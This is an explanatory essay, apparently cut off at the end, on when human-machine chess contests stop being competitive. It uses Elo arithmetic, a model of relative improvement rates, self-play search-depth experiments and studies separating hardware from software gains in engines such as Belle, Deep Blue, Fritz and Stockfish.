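# When a human-machine contest stops being competitive: rates of improvement in human skill and computing power

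## Ratings, matches and what makes a contest uncompetitive

Chess has the longest record of contests between people and machines. The first complete chess programs, in the late 1950s, played about as well as a beginner. In May 1997 Deep Blue, a computer IBM built to play chess, beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games. In the last major match between a person and a computer, in late 2006, Deep Fritz, a commercial program running on two ordinary processors, beat Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4–2.

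For most of those fifty years, it was easy to predict who would win a game between the best program and the best player. In the early decades it was the person, and by the end it was the machine. In between, either side had a real chance. When that period starts and how long it lasts depend on the initial difference in skill and on how much faster one side improves than the other. Measuring these requires rating people and programs on the same scale of playing strength.

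### The Elo rating

The Elo rating measures a chess player's strength. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, designed it for the United States Chess Federation, which introduced it in 1960. FIDE, the international chess federation, adopted it around 1970. A beginner is rated roughly 800 and a master 2200, and a player must reach 2500 to become a grandmaster. The highest rating any person has held is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen first reached in 2014.

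A rating means nothing by itself. If every player gained 1,000 points overnight, nothing would change, because only differences between ratings count. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, reduces the system to one rule: a given difference in rating corresponds to a given share of the points in a series of games. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The expected score, E, is the average number of points per game that a player should take, and the usual formula for it is

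E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Another way to read the formula is that every 400 points of difference multiply the ratio between the two sides' expected scores by ten. A player who is 400 points ahead should take ten points for each one the opponent takes, and a player who is 800 points ahead should take a hundred.

Official chess ratings use a printed table from FIDE's rating regulations (FIDE, 2023) instead of the formula. The table is based on a slightly different curve, but an older FIDE handbook text, *Some comments on the Rating system*, describes the formula as a close approximation to the tables. For small rating differences, the two agree to two decimal places.

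| Rating difference | Stronger side's expected score, by the formula | The same, in FIDE's table | Points the weaker side should take in six games, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.4 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 512 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Real results differ slightly from both. Regan notes that players with a 200-point advantage score slightly under 75%, because ratings are uncertain.

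After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score). FIDE sets K at 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400, and at up to 40 for newcomers. A grandmaster who beats an equally rated player therefore gains 5 points, and one who beats a much weaker player gains almost nothing.

### The gap and the competitive window

A game is one play of the contest, and a match is a fixed series of games with one overall winner. The gap is the machine's rating minus the rating of the best human, so it is negative while the human is stronger. The crossing is the moment when the gap is zero and each side can expect half the points.

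Here, a contest counts as competitive as long as both sides can expect at least 5% of the points. The competitive window is the period, in years, when this holds, and it extends both before and after the crossing. Outside it, one side expects more than 95% of the points and the contest is uncompetitive.

Setting E to the 0.95 threshold in the formula gives 10^(D/400) = 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the rating difference D is 400 × log₁₀ 19, or about 512. The window is open while the gap is between −512 and +512, a range of a little over 1,000 rating points. At its edge, the stronger side might win eighteen games out of twenty and draw the other two. In a six-game match, the weaker side should expect 0.3 points, less than a single draw.

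The 5% threshold is arbitrary. A threshold of 10% would put the edges of the window at 382 points, and one of 1% at about 798. Using FIDE's table instead of the formula puts the 5% edge at 470. These choices change the length of the window but do not move the crossing, because equal ratings give equal expected scores under all of them.

*Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, an article from the chess software and news company ChessBase, illustrates an uncompetitive pairing with a grandmaster rated 2650 who meets a player rated 1900. The difference is 750 points, and FIDE's table treats any difference above 735 as a certain win for the higher-rated player. The grandmaster therefore gains nothing from a win, but loses 5 points for a draw and 10 for a loss. Under the earlier rule, which treated any difference above 400 as 400, a win would still have brought 0.8 points. FIDE now keeps that cap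 only for players rated below 2650.

Once a contest is no longer competitive, its results reveal little about how far ahead the machine is, because a 6–0 score fits a gap of 600 rating points nearly as well as a gap of 1,000. The games also stop being worth playing. The grandmaster Andrew Soltis said in 2016 that Carlsen, then world champion, would not play against computers because he lost every time.

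Even inside the window, the gap is hard to measure. The longest series of machine ratings is the SSDF list, kept by the Swedish Chess Computer Association. According to AI Impacts, the association plays chess programs against one another on standard hardware. Regan points out that these games do not tie the programs' ratings to the human rating system. He puts the number of notable games between humans and machines under standard tournament conditions, over forty years, in the low hundreds, with at most a dozen for any major version of one machine. The United States federation calls a person's rating provisional when it is based on 25 games or fewer, so by that standard each of these machines had a provisional rating at best.

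Regan gets around the shortage of games by estimating a rating from the quality of the moves, which he measures with a strong program. This draws more information from each game, but the margins of error are still wide. For the 2006 match he estimates Deep Fritz at 2985, plus or minus 160, and Kramnik at 2740, plus or minus 265. The two ranges overlap, even though the machine won by two points.

### Four dates that people confuse

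When people say that machines overtook humans at chess in a certain year, they may mean any of four different events.

| Event | When it happened in chess |
|---|---|
| A machine first wins a game against a top player | 1988 against a grandmaster in a tournament; 1996 against the reigning champion at normal time limits |
| A machine first wins a match against the champion | 1997 |
| The best machine's rating passes the best human's | 2005 or 2006, on the SSDF list |
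| A person last beats a leading machine | November 2005 |

A machine can win a game against a stronger player. If it is rated 200 points below the champion, its expected score is 0.24 per game. If 30% of games are drawn, draws contribute 0.15 of that score, leaving a 9% chance of winning any one game. Over six games, the chance of at least one win is 43%. The machine's first win can therefore come years before its rating passes the champion's, and it tends to come sooner the more often they play.

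A match victory is better evidence, but a match is short. The 1997 score of 3½–2½ corresponds to a difference of only 58 rating points in the winner's favour. If the winner had lost one of the games it won, the score would have implied a 58-point difference in the opponent's favour. For this reason AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) does not treat the 1997 match as proof that Deep Blue had the higher rating. The date of a match victory also depends on when a sponsor pays for a match and the champion agrees to play.

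AI Impacts uses the SSDF list to date the rating crossing to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 against Kasparov's best of 2851. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the same list but dates the crossing to 2005, with the program Shredder 9 on an ordinary desktop processor. Another AI Impacts page says chess programs became superhuman in 1997, based on Deep Blue's match against Kasparov. Much of the gap between 1997 and 2006 comes from the hardware. Deep Blue was a purpose-built supercomputer, while the SSDF tests programs on machines that anyone could buy. Deep Blue also played too few games against people for a firm rating (*A closer look* charts it at 2900 and notes that the figure is a bit arbitrary).

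The last known human win against a leading program under normal tournament conditions is Ruslan Ponomariov's victory over Fritz on 21 November 2005. AI Impacts dates the crossing later than that, which looks impossible, because at the crossing the human should still take half the points, and occasional human wins should continue for years. There are probably two reasons for the discrepancy. SSDF ratings may be too low relative to human ratings, which would put the real crossing before 2006. People also mostly stopped playing. Kramnik drew four games and lost two in 2006, and few serious games on equal terms followed. By the arithmetic above, a person 200 points weaker than the machine would fail to win any of six games 57% of the time. So the date of the last human win reflects how many games people were willing to play as well as how strong the machines were.

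All four dates also depend on the time limit. In 1998 the program Rebel 10 beat Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world, in their fast games but lost to him in the two slow ones. This suggests that the program was stronger in fast games and perhaps still weaker in slow ones, though two slow games are weak evidence.

### How an engine chooses a move

An engine is a program that plays a game such as chess. The basic method goes back to Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about a thousand continuations, and a game of 40 moves a side gives about 10^120. Shannon calculated that a machine checking one such game every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. The engine therefore has to stop searching well short of the end of the game and estimate who is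 ahead.

Shannon proposed estimating the value of a chess position with a simple sum. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each weak pawn subtracts half a point, and each legal move adds a tenth of a point. The engine subtracts the opponent's total from its own.

The engine then chooses a move by looking ahead and assuming that the opponent will always find the best reply. Shannon illustrates this with three possible moves and three possible replies to each. The worst outcomes of the three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so the engine plays the first, which guarantees at least +1, even if the other two could lead to higher scores. A deeper search repeats this step over more moves. Search depth is counted in plies, where a ply is one move by one side.

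Search depth matters because the estimate is crude. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the sum shows White a queen ahead, and a search that stops there will choose badly. Searching one ply deeper corrects the error. Engines therefore follow captures and checks further than other moves, until the position is quiet, but they can still miss slower threats beyond the last ply they examine.

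Each extra ply in principle multiplies the work by about 30. Engines reduce this by skipping lines that cannot affect their choice of move. If the first reply to a move shows that the move is worse than one already examined, the engine can skip the other replies. Regan estimates that this shortcut, called alpha-beta search, reduces the multiplier to about 6 without losing accuracy at the given depth. Later programs brought it below 2 by searching unpromising moves less deeply, at some risk of missing something.

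Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in the three minutes that a tournament player has for an average move. If each additional ply multiplied the number of positions by 30, that would be enough to search about seven plies. With a multiplier of 6, it would be enough for between 13 and 14, which agrees with the 13 plies in a chart of Deep Blue's performance that Regan cites. With that multiplier, a computer six times as fast would have searched one ply deeper in the same time, and a computer 36 times as fast two plies deeper. So when hardware speed doubles at regular intervals, an engine's search deepens by regular steps, even if nobody improves the program.

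## A model with two rates of improvement

Suppose the best machine's rating rises by m points a year and the best human's by h points a year, and that both rates stay constant. The gap then moves by r = m − h points a year, which is the relative rate. If the gap today is G₀, the gap after t years is

G(t) = G₀ + r × t

The machine therefore draws level after −G₀ / r years, the size of the present gap divided by the relative rate. A machine that is 700 points behind and gains 70 points a year on the best human will draw level in ten years.

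The competitive window, from −512 to +512, is 1,023 points wide before rounding, so it lasts 1,023 / r years. In the example, it opens after 2.7 years and closes after 17.3. The starting gap affects when the window opens but not how long it lasts.

These formulas are arithmetic on the Elo scale and do not come from a published study of games. Researchers have published similar models, discussed below, for error rates and for the costs of competing technologies.

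| Relative rate (points a year) | Years to the crossing from 700 points behind | Length of the window (years) | Machine's expected score one year after the crossing | Shift in the crossing date if the gap is wrong by 100 points (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23.3 | 34.1 | 0.54 | 3.3 |
| 70 | 10.0 | 14.6 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.5 |

At 30 rating points a year, the contest stays competitive for a generation, but at 200 points a year, a champion who can expect to score 75% today can expect to score only 25% in two years.

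### Errors in the date

An error of 100 points in the present gap moves the crossing by 100 / r years, so the date is hardest to estimate when r is small. Errors of this size are realistic. Regan's estimate of Deep Fritz's strength in 2006 had a margin of 160 points either way, which would move the crossing by more than five years at a relative rate of 30 points a year and by less than one year at 200.

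An error in the relative rate matters more the further away the crossing is. If the gap is 700 points, a relative rate of 30 points a year closes it in 23 years, while 20 takes 35 years and 40 takes 17.5. At a rate of 200, the same 10-point error moves the date by only about two months either way.

If r is zero, the gap never changes and there is no crossing date. A short run of results can look like this even when the machine is about to overtake. A ChessBase article on results up to 2003 reports that computers were doing no better against opponents rated above 2550 than they had three years earlier. An estimate of r from those games alone would have been close to zero, yet AI Impacts puts the crossing on the SSDF list only three years later.

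The same article reports a very different pattern against weaker players. In seven consecutive tournaments against people rated below 2550, a computer finished with at least four more wins than losses, a margin computers had almost never reached before mid-2001. If the machines' ratings had risen, their scores should have improved against both groups. Either there were too few games to show the improvement against the stronger group, or a single rating per player was not enough to describe the results.

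### What the machine's rate consists of

The machine's yearly gain can be split into a part from hardware and a part from software:

m = a × c + s

Here a is the number of rating points that a tenfold increase in computing power brings, c is the number of tenfold increases per year, and s is the yearly gain from better programs.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) provides figures for this split, based on the ratings and computing power of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The programs gained an average of 37.6 rating points a year, while the computing power they used grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more points. Hardware therefore accounts for about 34 points a year (0.14 × 242), and everything else for fewer than 4.

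That split probably gives hardware too much credit. Programmers improved their software while computers got faster, so fitting a line to ratings and computing power credits hardware with some of the software gains. Thompson and colleagues cite a study according to which a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 100 MHz computer from 1994. Software gains of only 4 points a year could hardly explain that result. Separating the two effects properly requires experiments that run the same program on different hardware.

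The way engines search explains why m can stay roughly constant while computing power grows exponentially. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (Prost, 2012) cites experiments by the computer scientist Ken Thompson with his chess machine Belle, in which each extra ply of search was worth about 200 points. If an extra ply takes six times as much work, a computer that doubles in speed every 18 months gains a ply every 3.9 years, or about 52 points a year. If computing power grows by 38% a year, a ply takes 5.6 years and the gain is 36 points a year, close to the measured 37.6. Some of this agreement may be luck, since programmers also reduced the work needed for each extra ply over the period.

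### Exponential inputs and linear ratings

In January 2018, Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten used chess ratings to question claims that artificial intelligence will improve explosively. He made the argument in a series of posts published by the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). Computing power had grown by about 60% a year for decades, and chess algorithms had improved at a similar exponential pace, but chess ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years.

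Felten was responding to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that exponential gains in the designer's intelligence brought only linear gains in the quality of its designs. He calculated that intelligence at time T would then grow like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. He thought this plausible but did not claim to know whether designing machines is like chess.

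Some readers objected that a linear gain in Elo is really an exponential gain in quality. Felten explained their point in his next post, CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, using a second scale, "ExpElo", which is the exponential of the Elo rating. The ratio of two players' ExpElo ratings gives the same predictions as the difference between their Elo ratings, but a program that gains 70 Elo points every year improves by about 50% a year on the ExpElo scale. Any linear growth can be made exponential by changing the scale, and the reverse is also true.

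Felten answered that Elo is the natural measure because chess officials adopted it and because the United States federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. This is a weak argument, because officials needed a scale that would predict results among people, and many other scales would have done that equally well. A reader, Sami Liedes, commented that chess results only put players in order, so any number attached to that order is arbitrary. Felten accepted that this was arguably right for chess, but said that other tasks do have a natural measure, such as the share of images a program misidentifies.

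The two-rate model gives the same results whether skill is measured in Elo or ExpElo. Equal players have an Elo difference of 0 and an ExpElo ratio of 1. The edge of the competitive window is an Elo difference of 512, or an ExpElo ratio of 19, so a machine reaches it on the same day on either scale. The choice of scale does matter to Felten's argument about intelligence explosions, which depends on Elo being a measure of intelligence, and the chess record is not enough to settle whether it is.

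### Similar models for errors and costs

In the fourth post of the series, on the Center's blog Freedom to Tinker (2018), Felten described tasks on which people's error rate stays constant while the machine's falls exponentially. The two rates are equal at a time he calls t*. Both lines are straight on a logarithmic scale, so this is the two-rate model with h set to zero. If people are wrong 5% of the time and a machine is wrong 20% of the time but halves its error rate every two years, the two rates are equal after four years.

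Felten then considered what the machine is worth to someone who always uses the better of human and machine. Before t* it adds nothing, because people do the task. Its value rises sharply from t*, then levels off as errors approach zero. In the example, the machine achieves half of the possible improvement within two years of the crossing and seven eighths within six. Viewed over a long period, the rise looks like a sudden step. Felten noted that the model leaves out some effects, such as people using more of a service once it gets better. It also leaves out machines that are useful before t* because they are cheaper or because people work alongside them.

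*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) studies the costs of 53 technologies. One of its examples compares solar panels with a hypothetical competitor that costs a third as much. The price of solar panels falls by about 10% a year, while the competitor's stays flat on average. On a logarithmic scale the gap is ln 3, or 1.10, and it closes at 0.10 a year, so the prices are expected to cross after 11 years. This is the same calculation as −G₀ / r.

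In their model, the yearly change in cost is a steady trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The average squared error of a forecast τ years ahead grows roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/n, where n is the number of years of past data used to estimate the trend. The τ term comes from the accumulated shocks, and the τ²/n term comes from error in the estimated trend. The second term is the larger of the two when the forecast covers more years than the data.

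The uncertainty is wide even when the rates do not change. If the competitor's cost stayed constant, Farmer and Lafond's formula would give solar panels a 10% chance of being cheaper after five years, 50% after eleven and 78% after twenty. After eleven years the typical error is a factor of about 2.2 in cost, or almost eight years of progress at the trend rate. Farmer and Lafond tested their formula for the errors on more than 6,000 forecasts made from historical data. It fitted well, though actual progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at long horizons. All of their data are costs, and nobody has a comparable set of 53 human-machine contests to test the formula on game ratings.

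### Rates that change

The economist Arnold Kling gave the two-rate argument in words in *Computers win the race*, a blog post on chess. He wrote that people improve slowly and computers rapidly, so once a computer gets close to human ability, one should bet on it becoming much better within a few years. He compared this to running at nearly top speed from a creature that is gaining on you.

A reader replied with a different picture, in which the person stands at the top of a hill and the creature climbs half of the remaining distance every minute. After four minutes it has covered 94% of the way, but it never arrives. The reader thought Kling's picture fitted tasks limited by computing power, while the hill might fit tasks that nobody understands well enough to program. Another comment recalled a graph in a 1970 economics textbook by Paul Samuelson, in which Soviet output per person was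 catching up quickly with American output and might pass it as early as 1985. It never did, and in the model's terms, r shrank before the gap closed.

A program's rating can also jump suddenly. In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search to Go, a method that judges a move by sampling many possible continuations. According to Thompson and colleagues, it improved Go programs significantly. A sudden gain of J points brings the crossing forward by J / r years, so a jump of 300 points at a relative rate of 70 points a year brings it forward by a little over four years. In their data, computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings but only 49% in Go. The typical distance between a program's rating and the fitted line is 180 points in chess and 396 in Go. Go programs gained 84 points a year on average, so an error of 396 points in the gap would shift the predicted crossing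 by almost five years even if people did not improve.

The human rate may depend on the machine's. Prost describes how chess experts in the 1980s used computer databases of past games but ignored engines, which were too weak to help. By the early 2000s they were using engines to play practice games, test opening ideas and look for mistakes in their own games. So h may start to rise just as the machine catches up with human players.

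Suppose that once the machine is ahead, people learn enough from it to close a fraction k of the gap G each year. The gap then grows by r − k × G a year and levels off at r / k. With r = 70, the window closes 7.3 years after the crossing if people learn nothing from the machine, and after about 13 years if they close 10% of the gap each year. If they close more than about 14% a year, the gap never reaches 512 and the contest stays competitive. Learning on that scale did not happen in chess, where the highest human rating rose by only 31 points between 1999 and 2014.

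### Ratings that predict the wrong winner

A single rating per player works only if skill is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. In rock-paper-scissors, every option gets the same rating, so the ratings predict an even result for each pairing, even though paper always beats rock.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, found the same problem among Go programs. They compared the program Zen with two versions of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other using a policy network, which suggests moves.

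| Pairing | First program's share of wins, predicted from Elo ratings | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Value-network version against policy-network version | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Value-network version against Zen | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Policy-network version against Zen | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The value-network version usually beat the policy-network version, the policy-network version always beat Zen, and Zen usually beat the value-network version. Balduzzi and colleagues corrected this by giving each program two extra numbers that describe how its style interacts with an opponent's. The predicted chance of winning then became 0.72 for the value-network version against the policy-network version, 0.46 for the value-network version against Zen, and 0.98 for the policy-network version against Zen.

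The error for the two AlphaGo versions is equivalent to about 210 rating points. An error of that size between a machine and a particular champion would move the date when they are evenly matched by three years at a relative rate of 70 points a year. The machine could also pass the highest-rated person and still lose to someone ranked lower. However, the example involves only three programs, which the researchers chose because an earlier study had found the cycle, so it does not show how common such cycles are between people and machines.

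Balduzzi and colleagues also point out that a program's rating rises if the pool contains many copies of an opponent it beats. This is a reason to be cautious about any rating list on which engines mostly play one another.

### The ceiling in chess

In chess, the machine's rating cannot keep rising in a straight line forever, because no player can do better than perfect play. Regan uses draws to argue this. Suppose today's best engine can draw a share d of its games against any opponent, even a perfect one. Its expected score is then at least d / 2, which limits how much higher the opponent's rating can be. If the engine can always draw 20% of its games, it scores at least 0.10 and no opponent can be rated more than 382 points above it. If it can draw half, the limit is 191 points. The engine may have to randomize its moves so that an opponent cannot prepare for a known weakness.

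Felten reached a similar conclusion from error rates and called the limit the "Rating of God". CITP used Regan's research to estimate it at around 3600. Felten put the best program on his graph, Stockfish, at about 3400 and DeepMind's AlphaZero at perhaps 3500. Chess ratings had been rising by about 50 points a year, so he expected them to level off within a few years. Thompson and colleagues give the best program a rating of 3547 in July 2021, still below the estimated limit, though ratings from different lists are not strictly comparable.

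Regan expects the ceiling to be higher in Go, where games last more than a hundred moves for each player and a tiny difference can separate a win from a loss. The ratings that Thompson and colleagues collected are consistent with this. The best Go program in their data, AlphaGo Zero, is 1,335 points above the top human player, while the best chess program is 665 points above the top human.

The ceiling affects whether the window ever closes, but not the date of a crossing that happens well below the ceiling. In chess, a limit of 3600 is 718 points above the best rating any person has held, so machines could leave the window long before reaching the limit. If perfect play in some game were less than 512 points better than the best human, the contest would stay competitive however fast computers became. Checkers, for example, is a draw if both sides play perfectly, and a person who could draw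 more than one game in ten against a perfect program would stay inside the window.

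## What extra computing power buys in playing strength

The machine's rate in the two-rate model depends on *a*, the number of rating points that a tenfold increase in computing power adds. The most direct way to measure *a* is to have a program play a copy of itself that searches deeper or runs faster. Both copies have the same chess knowledge, so the score measures how much the extra search improves play.

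### Engines that play themselves

Ken Thompson published the first experiment on how much playing strength a chess machine gains by searching deeper in 1982, using his machine Belle. He ran five 20-game matches between versions of Belle that searched one ply (one move by one side) apart, from 3 plies against 4 up to 7 against 8. The 3-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the 4-ply version, a difference of 241 rating points. The 4-ply version scored 5½ against the 5-ply version, a difference of 168. Over all five matches, the gain averaged 246 rating points per ply.

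In 1983 Ken Thompson and Joe Condon published a larger test, in which six versions of Belle, searching 4 to 9 plies, all played one another, again with 20 games per pairing. The average gain fell to 217 points per ply. Regan reports that the gains diminished beyond a depth of 7. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, sees only a slight hint of a decline, starting at 6 plies, and says the results are not statistically significant.

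By 1997 researchers had run similar tests on six other programs. The last column of the table gives each result in points per tenfold increase in computing power, assuming an extra ply takes six times the work.

| Program | Year | Games in total (per match) | Average gain | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1982 | 100 (20) | 246 per ply | 320 |
| Belle | 1983 | 300 (20) | 217 per ply | 280 |
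| TechMate | 1988 | 6,882 (32 to 1,367) | 156 per doubling of search time | 520 |
| Hitech | 1990 | 1,056 with Lotech (16) | 195 per ply | 250 |
| Lotech | 1990 | 1,056 with Hitech (16) | 232 per ply | 300 |
| Zugzwang | 1994 | 450 (50) | 109 per doubling of speed | 360 |
| Phoenix | 1996 | 120 (20) | 228 per ply | 290 |
| The Turk | 1997 | 480 (80) | about 200 per ply | 260 |

Most of the results lie between 250 and 360 rating points, and none of the tests showed a clear decline with depth, but most of the matches were far too short to show one. If the deeper version scores 15 points in 20 games, the formula Heinz uses gives a 95% range of 0.56 to 0.94 for its true expected score, or 42 to 477 rating points. Heinz estimated that each match needs at least 1,000 games. A 75% score over 1,000 games would narrow the range to 167 to 217 rating points.

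Heinz then ran an experiment of that size with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time. He first checked the setup with 2,500 games between identical copies, in which White scored 51.4%. Then he played seven matches between versions that differed by one ply in search depth, 14,650 games in all.

| Depths in plies | Games | Deeper version's wins | Draws | Gain in rating points |
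|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 56% | 31% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 55% | 36% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 49% | 40% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 44% | 45% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 41% | 48% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 38% | 51% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 36% | 52% | 84 |

The value of an extra ply halved as the search got deeper, from 169 rating points to 84. Heinz's 95% confidence ranges show that each ply from the ninth to the twelfth was worth less than the sixth or the seventh. He could not say exactly how fast the value fell, and he had tested only one program. Guy Haworth later recalculated the confidence levels and found them higher than Heinz had claimed.

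The deeper version lost between 10% and 13% of its games at every depth, so nearly all of the decline came from wins that turned into draws. In other tests that Heinz describes, the program Crafty still switched to a new best move in 15% to 17% of positions with each extra ply between 9 and 14. The new moves were presumably better than the old ones by smaller and smaller margins.

The gain from faster hardware need not fall along with the gain per ply, because an extra ply also came to require less computation. If each extra ply takes six times the computation, 84 points per ply equals 108 points per tenfold increase in computing power. If better pruning has reduced that to twice the computation, the same 84 points per ply equals 279 points per tenfold increase. With computing power growing at 38% a year, the machine would gain about 15 points a year in the first case and 39 in the second.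 Part of the apparent gain from hardware therefore depends on how well the program uses it.

### The dispute of 1990

In 1990 two groups from Carnegie Mellon University published opposite conclusions about how far deeper search could take a chess machine. Hans Berliner's group had built Hitech, which in 1988 became the first machine the chess world recognized as playing above the 2400 level. The group also made Lotech, a version of Hitech with less chess knowledge, to see how much that knowledge mattered. Six versions of each program, searching from 4 to 9 plies, played one another in the 1,056 games listed above.

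Berliner's group concluded that earlier projections had repeatedly overestimated the gains from search, and that searching slightly deeper could not make up for a gap in knowledge. In the group's view, deeper search without more knowledge would not lead to world championship chess "in any foreseeable time".

An extra ply was worth 195 points to Hitech and 232 to Lotech, the program with less knowledge. If both programs searched one ply deeper, Lotech would catch up by only 37 points. At that rate, both would need more than five extra plies for Lotech to close a knowledge gap of 200 points, which is consistent with the claim about small increases. But with only 16 games per match, the difference between 195 and 232 could easily be due to chance. The results were too uncertain to support a forecast about championship chess in either direction.

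Feng-hsiung Hsu's group built Deep Thought, which had a rating of 2552 and was the first machine to beat a grandmaster in regulation play. The group projected that a machine with a basic search of 14 or 15 plies, which followed selected lines beyond 30 plies, would reach a rating of 3400. At 200 points per ply, that 848-point gain corresponds to a little over four extra plies.

Regan places Deep Blue, Deep Thought's successor, between the two projections. It searched about 13 plies and beat the world champion in 1997, which Berliner's group had not expected from deeper search alone. But its strength was far below 3400. Regan estimates it at 2850, plus or minus 190, from the moves it played in 1997. He also cites a 1998 chart by Hans Moravec, on which the ratings of chess machines rise in a nearly straight line to about 2700 at 11 plies. At 200 points per ply, a 13-ply machine should have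 reached 3100, but the chart puts Deep Blue at 2700 to 2750. The last two plies therefore added about 75 points each on Regan's estimate, and 25 or fewer on Moravec's. Both figures agree with the diminishing returns that Heinz measured later, although the margins of error are wide.

Deep Blue did not cleanly test either projection. Its search was one or two plies short of the depth Hsu's group had specified. Its designers also worked on its evaluation of positions, including a term for tempo (the ability to make threats), so search depth was not the only thing that changed. Ken Thompson's guess was closer than either projection. In 2005 he recalled that his rough calculations in the early 1980s had a machine reaching "world class" at around 12 or 13 plies.

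### Comparing programs across sixty years

Thompson and colleagues measured how much playing strength rises with computing power by comparing different programs from 1957 to 2019 instead of versions of one program. They measured computing power as the number of positions a program examines per second. Their ratings come from games against people until 2006 and from games between engines after that. The ratings from engine games may overstate a program's strength against people.

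Their result of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power equals 73 points per doubling, or 188 per ply if each additional ply takes six times the work. It is a little below most of the self-play results and close to the 200 points per tenfold increase that the Deep Blue team assumed when planning its hardware.

How much of the 34 points a year that go with computing power really came from hardware depends on how fast the programs improved during the same years. Suppose that a tenfold increase in computing power really brings a points, and that better software brings s points a year. If computing power grows by c tenfold steps a year, each step takes 1/c years, and software adds s/c points in that time. A line fitted to ratings and computing power alone will therefore have a slope of

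a + s / c

If computing power grows by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year (c = 0.14), a slope of 242 could mean that hardware adds 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power and software adds none. It could also mean that hardware adds 120 points per tenfold increase and software adds 17 points a year. The data would look the same in both cases, and computing power would appear to explain 88% of the variation.

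Thompson and colleagues argue that the relationship is causal, since engineers have shown by experiment that programs improve with more computing power, and the owners of these systems would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on hardware that did not help. These arguments show that a is greater than zero, but not how large it is.

Spending also affects the date of the crossing. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the hardware used for chess peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and has fallen since. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, a sponsor who pays for a machine 100 times as fast as an ordinary one gains 484 points, or almost 13 years of progress at the average rate. This helps explain why Deep Blue beat the champion about nine years before ordinary computers passed the best human rating on the SSDF list.

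### The contribution of software

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) studied game playing, logic problems, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimization and machine learning, and estimated that better algorithms had brought gains 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware. Chess programs had improved by about 50 points a year over four decades, and the evidence was consistent with hardware causing about half of this, though she describes the chess estimates as very noisy. If hardware contributed half of the 37.6 points a year in the data of Thompson and colleagues, *a* would be about 134 instead of 242.

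Grace also criticized an earlier argument for 200 points per ply. David Levy and Monroe Newborn had pointed out that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained 200 points for each extra ply that faster hardware allowed. This measures the effect of hardware only if software made almost no progress in those eleven years, which Grace found implausible.

The effects of better hardware and better programs are easy to confuse on the SSDF list. Its top rating rose fairly smoothly by about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007, then barely changed until it jumped at the end of 2008. At that time the association moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also jumped, so much of the increase came from the program. The average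 program on the SSDF list gained 120 points from the new computers. Grace attributes 30 to 60 points to each doubling of the number of processors and about 30 to the operating system, which leaves 0 to 30 for the doubling of processor speed. Chess programmers' rule of thumb was about 60 points per doubling of speed. Even that is only 200 points per tenfold increase, less than any of the self-play tests of the 1980s and 1990s had found.

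In 2014 Albert Silver tested the effect of software directly, after hearing two strong players argue that faster computers were behind all the real progress of the previous ten years (Silver 2014, *Komodo 8*). He ran Komodo 8, then a new engine, on a smartphone against a top engine of 2006 on a desktop computer about 50 times as fast. According to Regan, the phone won easily.

A fiftyfold advantage in speed is worth about 410 points at 242 per tenfold increase, or about 340 at 60 per doubling. Eight years of better software must have been worth at least as much, or more than 40 points a year. This estimate is rough because the match was small and because Silver measured the difference in speed by timing Komodo on both devices, so the older engine may have gained less from the faster one. Those eight years also included the unusually large jump in 2008. Still, the regression leaves fewer than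 4 points a year for software, which would have been far too little to overcome that handicap.

### A modern engine on a 1990s computer

If software improved this much, a modern program should reach champion level on much older hardware. Hippke tested this in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) with Stockfish 8, a strong engine from 2016. He simulated 10,000 matches against slower versions of the same engine and against older engines. To imitate slower computers, he limited how many positions the engine could examine and used old benchmarks to match each limit to a year.

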